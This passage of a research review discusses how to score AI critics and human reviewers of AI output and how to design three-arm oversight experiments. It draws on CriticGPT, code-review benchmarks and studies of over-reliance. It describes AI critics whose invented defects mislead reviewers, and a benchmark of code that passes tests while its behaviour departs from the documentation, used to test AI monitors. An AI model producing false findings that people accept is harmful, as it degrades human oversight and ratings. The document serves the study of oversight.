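Averaging is also difficult when reviews are empty or items have no defects. A review with no findings has a precision of 0/0. If testers leave such reviews out of the average, an overseer can avoid lowering its average precision by reporting nothing on hard items. For an item with no defects, recall is 0/0, and F1 is also 0/0 if the overseer correctly reports nothing. F1 on that item is zero whether the overseer reports one false finding or twenty.

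Suppose half the items in a study are clean. Overseer A has a mean F1 of 0.50 on the faulty items and makes no findings on the clean ones. Overseer B has a mean F1 of 0.60 on the faulty items and makes one false finding on each clean one.

| Treatment of clean items | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Count an undefined F1 as 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Count an undefined F1 as 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
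| Leave out only the undefined scores | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Some software sets this by default, without the testers noticing. Pooling avoids undefined scores because each false finding on a clean item adds one to the total. But A still gets no credit for correctly reporting no defects.

F-beta gives no credit for correctly reporting nothing. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains that this suits document search, where a system shouldn't gain credit for leaving out millions of irrelevant documents. Clean copies, however, are included to test whether critiques avoid false findings. Testers should therefore report false findings on clean copies separately and calculate F-beta on the faulty ones.

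### Resampling whole items

Even with a fixed balance and a fixed average, a lead may be due to the particular items in the study. The usual way to check is a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many items as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every protocol's score on the drawn items, keeping all the findings and defects of each item together.
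3. Record the difference between the protocols.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Drawing single findings or defects instead of whole items would usually make the interval too narrow. Using the same drawn items for every protocol also matters, because a hard document lowers every protocol's score and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between scores.

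Testers can also count how often each protocol comes first in the repeats, separately for F0.5, F1 and F2. These counts show whether the winner depends more on the choice of items or the choice of b. The bicycle example has only one item, so every repeat would be identical. It can't show how the protocols would do on a different analysis, however many defects it contains.

### Two references for the same tools in CODEREVIEWBENCH

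CODEREVIEWBENCH measures commercial code review tools against two quite different references, so it shows how the balance of precision and recall interacts with the choice of defect list. For the first reference, Zhang and colleagues collect reviews from public GitHub projects. GPT-5 Nano extracts the tool's suggestions and the problems that developers fixed after the review, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers acted on. Recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had suggested. The data cover more than 500,000 code changes and 18 tools.

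The second reference is a list of 136 issues that experts identified in 50 code changes. Every tool reviews the same 50 changes, whereas in the first data set each tool reviews different code.

Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark and paid for the study. One works for Greptile and another for Augment, and both companies sell tools that the benchmark ranks. The expert list builds on data that those two companies released, and the researchers say they audited and revised that data independently.

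The table shows the five best tools under each measure for developer data from 21 March to 20 April 2026. All scores are percentages.

| Place | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cubic 75.5 | Cubic 67.2 | Cubic 57.6 | CodeRabbit 50.8 | CodeRabbit 49.9 |
| 2 | Greptile 72.6 | Greptile 60.9 | Qodo 53.0 | Cubic 50.5 | Qodo 47.2 |
| 3 | Cursor 68.6 | Gemini 59.5 | Gemini 52.8 | Qodo 49.3 | Cubic 46.6 |
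| 4 | Graphite 68.3 | Cursor 57.5 | CodeRabbit 52.3 | Sourcery 48.4 | Sourcery 46.4 |
| 5 | Codex 66.1 | Qodo 57.3 | Claude 51.9 | Claude 48.2 | Claude 46.0 |

Ten of the 15 tools rank in the top five on at least one measure, so most vendors could cite a measure that favors their tool. Only Cubic ranks in the top five on all five measures. In a separate ranking of 11 tools, CodeRabbit rises from eighth on F0.5 to first on F2, while Greptile falls from second to seventh. The rank correlation between F0.5 and F2 is 0.27, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

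Some gaps between tools are too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole days of data 2,000 times and found that a typical F1 score is accurate to about one percentage point. CodeRabbit leads Cubic on F2 by 0.3 points. Of the 66 pairs among 12 tools, 40 have F1 intervals that don't overlap. The researchers treat the other 26 as too close to separate, which is a little too cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

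The intervals also don't account for differences in who uses each tool. Average F1 falls from 62.5% on changes of up to 50 lines to 34.8% on changes of 1,000 lines or more, almost entirely because recall falls, so a tool whose customers write small changes has an advantage. Adjusting precision for nine such factors kept the order broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but moved GitHub's Copilot from slightly below average to slightly above.

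The researchers then compared the rankings from the two references for the 11 tools that appear in both:

| Measure | Rank correlation between the two references |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 |
| F0.3 | 0.66 |
| F0.5 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.53 |
| F1 | −0.05 |

The two references roughly agree on which tools are precise, though with 11 tools the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94. They don't agree on F1 at all, even though it combines precision and recall, which both correlate positively. This is probably because F1 stays close to the lower of the two rates. Developers fix many problems that the tool didn't mention, which lowers recall, so precision measured against their actions is about 1.5 times recall on average. The expert list omits some valid concerns that the tools raise, which lowers measured precision, so against that list precision is only about 0.8 times recall.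 F1 therefore depends mostly on recall when tools are scored against developers' actions, and mostly on precision when they are scored against the expert list.

 

The expert list also has errors, both omissions and doubtful entries. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the tools' unmatched comments, they found 41 concerns that at least three independent tools had raised but the list lacked, equal to about 30% of the list's length. One was an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. Agreement between tools doesn't prove a concern is valid, since the tools may tend to make the same mistakes, and some of the 41 are minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose. All 20 tools missed the same six listed issues, four of which are minor points of style. At least three other entries are wrong or debatable.

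Kumar and colleagues ran two models on the same list of 136 issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 56 issues and produced 116 unmatched findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 30 and produced 55. Sonnet has the higher precision, 35.3% to 32.6%, but the difference is so small that Haiku scores higher even on F0.5, which favors precision, by 0.34 to 0.32. If the unmatched findings are all false, Sonnet is the better choice only when finding an issue is worth reading between 1.8 and 2.3 false findings. Below that range, neither review is worth reading, and above it, Haiku's 26 additional issues outweigh its 61 additional false findings.

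## Comparing people alone, AI critics and people with AI critics

In the bicycle example, the person with the critic found six listed defects and the person alone found four. Two reviews aren't enough to show that the critic made the difference, because the person who used it may have been a better reviewer. An experiment on AI assistance has to rule out explanations like this, and the first step is to find out how much people miss without help.

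### What people miss on their own

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed small Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

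Results varied widely between people and between tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The easiest defect had a success rate of 75% and the hardest had 8%.

People also miss errors in work that requires no programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a technology company to use a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

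In scientific reviewing, the rate can be much lower. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Conference reviewers also have to judge a paper's originality and importance, so they would probably find more in a dedicated search for errors.

These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the programmers had to fix the defect while the conference reviewers only had to mention it. None of them can replace an unassisted group in a new experiment.

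### Designing the comparison

A full comparison has three arms, or groups of reviews: people alone, the AI critic alone, and people who can see the critic's output. It should meet these conditions:

- **Every arm reviews the same items.** If one arm had received the easiest task in the programming study and another the hardest, their success rates would have differed by 67 percentage points without any effect of AI.
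- **Nobody reviews an item twice.** Someone who has reviewed the bicycle analysis alone already knows some of its defects. People can still work in both arms if they get different items in each.
- **The order varies.** Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two rounds of tasks and showed them their results in between. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. If everyone had worked alone in the first round and with a critic in the second, this improvement could have passed for an effect of the critic.
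- **Time is equal or recorded.** An equal limit shows which protocol makes better use of an hour. Without a limit, the testers need to report the extra time alongside the extra defects.
- **Raters don't know the source of a review.** McAleese and colleagues found that people gave their own critiques higher ratings than independent raters did.
- **The critic-alone arm uses the same critiques that people saw.** Otherwise a difference between the critic and the assisted people could come from one unusually good or bad critique.
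- **The software logs what people do with each AI finding.** They can keep it, edit it or drop it, and they can add findings of their own.

Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find the defect, but fixing it also took time.

### Separating the critic's contribution

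The logs show where the text of a finding came from, but they can't show whether the person would have found the defect anyway. For that, the testers need the people who worked alone. Suppose ten people review the bicycle analysis alone and ten others review it with the critic. The averages match the original example: four listed defects and one false finding per person alone, and six defects and two false findings with the critic. (The table leaves out valid findings that are not on the original list.)

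| Total across ten reviews | Alone | With critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine defects the critic reported | 33 | 58 | +25 |
| The one defect the critic missed | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| False findings people wrote themselves | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| False findings people accepted from the critic | – | 16 | +16 |

Suppose the log shows that 52 of the 58 detections in the first row were critic comments that people kept or edited. Crediting the critic with all 52 would greatly exaggerate its effect. Judging by the unassisted group, people would have made about 33 of the 58 detections without the critic, so it added about 25.

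The critic also did some harm. Seven of the ten people alone found the defect that the critic had missed, but only two of those with the critic did, perhaps because they focused on the places it pointed to. The net gain is therefore 20 detections, but there were also ten more false findings.

The same log shows how well people filtered the critic's output. Each of the ten people saw 12 false findings and correct reports of nine listed defects. Together, they accepted 16 of the 120 false findings, removing 87%. They included the real defect in their reviews in 58 of 90 cases, leaving it out in 36%.

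Automatically merging each unassisted review with the critic's list provides a useful extra baseline. Seven of the ten people found the one defect the critic missed, so merging would give an average recall of 0.97, well above the 0.60 for people who used the critic. But it would also leave about 13 false findings in each review instead of two. In this example, people contribute mainly by removing false findings.

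These are averages, so they don't show which detections the critic caused. Testers could find out by having people submit their own findings before they see the critique, but results from that protocol may not apply to people who see the critique from the start. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite evidence that making people decide before they see AI advice can reduce their over-reliance on it.

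### Critiques of summaries in 2022

Saunders and colleagues used much of this design in an early test of AI assistance. Their reviewers read summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text and wrote as many criticisms as they could. The summaries came from three sources: an AI model, a person writing honestly, and the same person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to detect. Each set of three summaries went to six reviewers who had not seen the text before. Each reviewer took one summary, either with or without AI critiques.

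Assisted reviewers saw up to eight critiques, with those the model rated most helpful at the top. They could click a button to copy a critique into their review and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Reviewers had no time limit, and assistance made little difference to how long they took.

People with assistance wrote about 50% more criticisms than unassisted people. They took about as many from the model as unassisted people wrote in total, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own. They may not have looked as hard, or the model's criticisms may have already covered the points they would have made.

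The summaries by the model and by honest people contained only natural flaws, and no independent list showed whether the additional criticisms were correct. The people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries, however, recorded the flaw they intended, usually one per summary. They then checked whether reviewers had found it and judged whether each criticism was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
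|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The gain of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since each percentage in the first row has a standard error of about 5 points. The nearly constant share of valid criticisms is a little misleading, because the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. Assisted reviewers made roughly two additional valid criticisms for each additional invalid one.

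The experiment shows that critiques helped these reviewers, but it had no critic-alone arm, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers improved on the critiques. The texts were also short, at roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words.

### How the CriticGPT study collected its bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues added the missing comparison group and studied computer code instead of summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and compared its critiques with those of human contractors working alone and contractors using CriticGPT. The code was mostly short Python that ChatGPT had written in answer to real requests.

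The researchers tested the reviewers on two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

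The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. If a critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time therefore passes the test 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time.

The second set contained natural bugs that a contractor had pointed out while rating ChatGPT's answers. These bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find.

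Using both sets of bugs was a sensible precaution, since each could favour one side. The natural bugs favour people because the set includes only bugs that people had found. The inserted bugs disadvantage AI critics, as contractors chose them partly for being hard for an AI. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs like these, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among them.

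### Ratings, pre-filled critiques and the length search

Raters saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique included the known bug from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"), with 4 meaning unsure. They used similar scales for severe omissions, nitpicks and invented problems.

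The human reviewers were among the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. In the assisted condition, reviewers opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

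The researchers could also adjust how much CriticGPT reported. They used a search procedure with these steps:

1. Force the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and generate four versions.
2. Keep the two versions that score highest on a reward model, a separate AI model trained to predict how raters would judge a critique.
3. Extend both with another quotation and comment, again in four versions each, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
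4. From the 28 critiques this produces, choose the one with the highest total score.

The total score is

total score = reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Four settings produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Longer critiques were more likely to cover every serious problem, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug.

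### What the human-critic teams achieved

On the inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If the main problem was that people wrote too few comments, asking them for more might close part of the gap. A future study could test this by adding a fourth arm.

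On the natural bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone. The critiques written with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems, though still more than those by contractors alone.

The researchers plotted the share of comprehensive critiques against the rate of spurious problems for each length setting, which gave a curve of the trade-offs available from the model alone. Teams of people and AI critics did better than this curve, with fewer spurious problems than model-only critiques of equal comprehensiveness. Jain and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the teams could not exceed the AI's own performance, which is true of comprehensiveness but overlooks the reduction in spurious problems.

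Raters' overall preferences also show little sign that people improved CriticGPT's critiques. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of contractors alone 62.8% of the time, and preferred the teams' critiques to those of contractors alone 60.4% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error.

The curve is based on raters' judgments of whole critiques, not on precision and recall calculated from counts. A critique was "comprehensive" if a rater thought it left out nothing clear and severe, so a rater who overlooked a bug could rate a critique comprehensive even though it missed that bug. The measure of spurious problems recorded only whether a critique contained an invented problem. It therefore treated a critique with nine correct comments and one invented bug (a precision of 0.90) the same as one with a single correct comment and one invented bug (0.50). Raters also agreed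 less on these questions than on whether a critique had caught the specified bug.

McAleese and colleagues also didn't know which point on the curve was best for training AI models. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data at each setting and compare the resulting models, which they considered too expensive. An F-beta score or a cost model could rank the settings for a human reader, but it wouldn't show which one is best for training.

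### Experiments since CriticGPT

No published experiment appears to have repeated the full three-arm comparison with known defects in long work made by AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar gap, with no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research, and no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production.

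The closest later experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), used six ordinary software projects in Python or Java. In it, 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of code with inserted problems. Some worked from scratch, and others started from a ChatGPT review that they could edit, cut or extend. The AI review strongly influenced what the developers who received it did. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), it was counterproductive, because developers looked only at the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

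The second row of the worked table represents this harm. It could also have occurred in the CriticGPT study, where people seldom added comments to a pre-filled critique. The harm should matter less as critics miss fewer defects, but it would then mostly affect the defects that critics can't find, where human help is most valuable. Testers can measure it by including some defects they know the critic missed.

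Newer benchmarks have suitable long, agent-related material but mostly use it to test AI models. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered software projects so that five documented behaviours changed while all the existing tests still passed. In one example, a program that scores answers uses a looser measure of similarity instead of exact matching. A separate test for each change confirms that the behaviour differs from the documentation. Human reviewers agreed on the final descriptions of 468 of the 500 changes. The experiments compare eight AI models as monitors, and five case studies illustrate how people could use the results. The same projects would work well in a three-arm study with human reviewers.

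Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people on finished agent work, but with AI-related summaries instead of a critic. In one of their studies, participants used one of three displays to judge whether an agent's answer was correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. However, each display came with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

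They then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old interface. Accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher. All three estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but the confidence result is a good reason to record confidence as well as defects.

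### When false findings mislead people

The worked table assumes that people reject most of a critic's false findings. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could detect errors planted in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The experts caught 51% of the planted false findings and 40% of the planted omissions, and they objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers of AI critiques did no better, about half of a critic's false findings could end up in the final review.

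However, the experts could fail to object to an error without adopting it. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the planted errors, and the study counts 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, as misdirected. Often they recognised that the AI was wrong and left their own rating unchanged.

How an AI presents its advice can matter as much as its accuracy. Jain and colleagues had people check 1,918 factual sentences written by AI. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

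The researchers tried ten kinds of assistance on these difficult sentences. When people saw the AI checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better on sentences where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the checker judged the easier sentences and people with this evidence judged the difficult ones.

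As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A short experiment with new reviewers could therefore exaggerate a critic's long-term value. The study also suggests that critics could present evidence and let the person draw the conclusion. The bicycle critic, for example, could show a trip from 23:50 to 00:10 that appears in both days' totals, instead of asserting that line 40 is wrong.

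### Do better defect reports lead to better judgements?

McAleese and colleagues explicitly assume that people who catch more bugs will give better ratings, and that better ratings will produce better AI models. They note that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings.

People with an AI critic can find more defects and still reach worse verdicts. Suppose people must accept or reject 100 analyses, of which 50 are sound and 50 are flawed. Alone, they reject 30 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones, so 75 verdicts are correct. With a critic, they reject 40 of the flawed ones, but they also reject 18 of the sound ones because they believe its false findings, so only 72 verdicts are correct. A study that used only flawed analyses would count this critic as a success because it would miss the added rejections of sound work.

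One of OpenAI's experiments tested verdicts directly, using pairs of programs written for difficult programming contests. In each pair, one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw AI critiques of both and had 20 minutes to choose the correct program without running either. The critiques made no significant difference, probably because the critic couldn't find the bugs. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. They also used an early critic without the length search, so a modern critic might do better.

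Another of their results looks more encouraging but is hard to interpret. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the gap probably comes from CriticGPT flagging worse answers, and some could come from people believing false critiques. Having a third group review the same flagged answers without critiques would separate the effect of selecting the answers from the effect of reading the critiques.

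Studies of question answering provide more direct evidence about verdicts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, and they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

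Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always. The researchers found no overall advantage for the simple forms of assistance they tested, but showing people arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions the system got wrong. In a second study, people researched the system's answers online, some with guidance from the system and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the incorrect ones.

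They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Much of the advantage may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. People can do this without being able to recognise a bad argument, and it helps less as models come to know nearly everything their reviewers know. Similarly, a person reviewing a critique could add the few defects they notice and leave the rest unchanged. This could raise recall even if the person can't tell a real defect from an invented one, so a study also needs to report which of the critic's false findings people removed.
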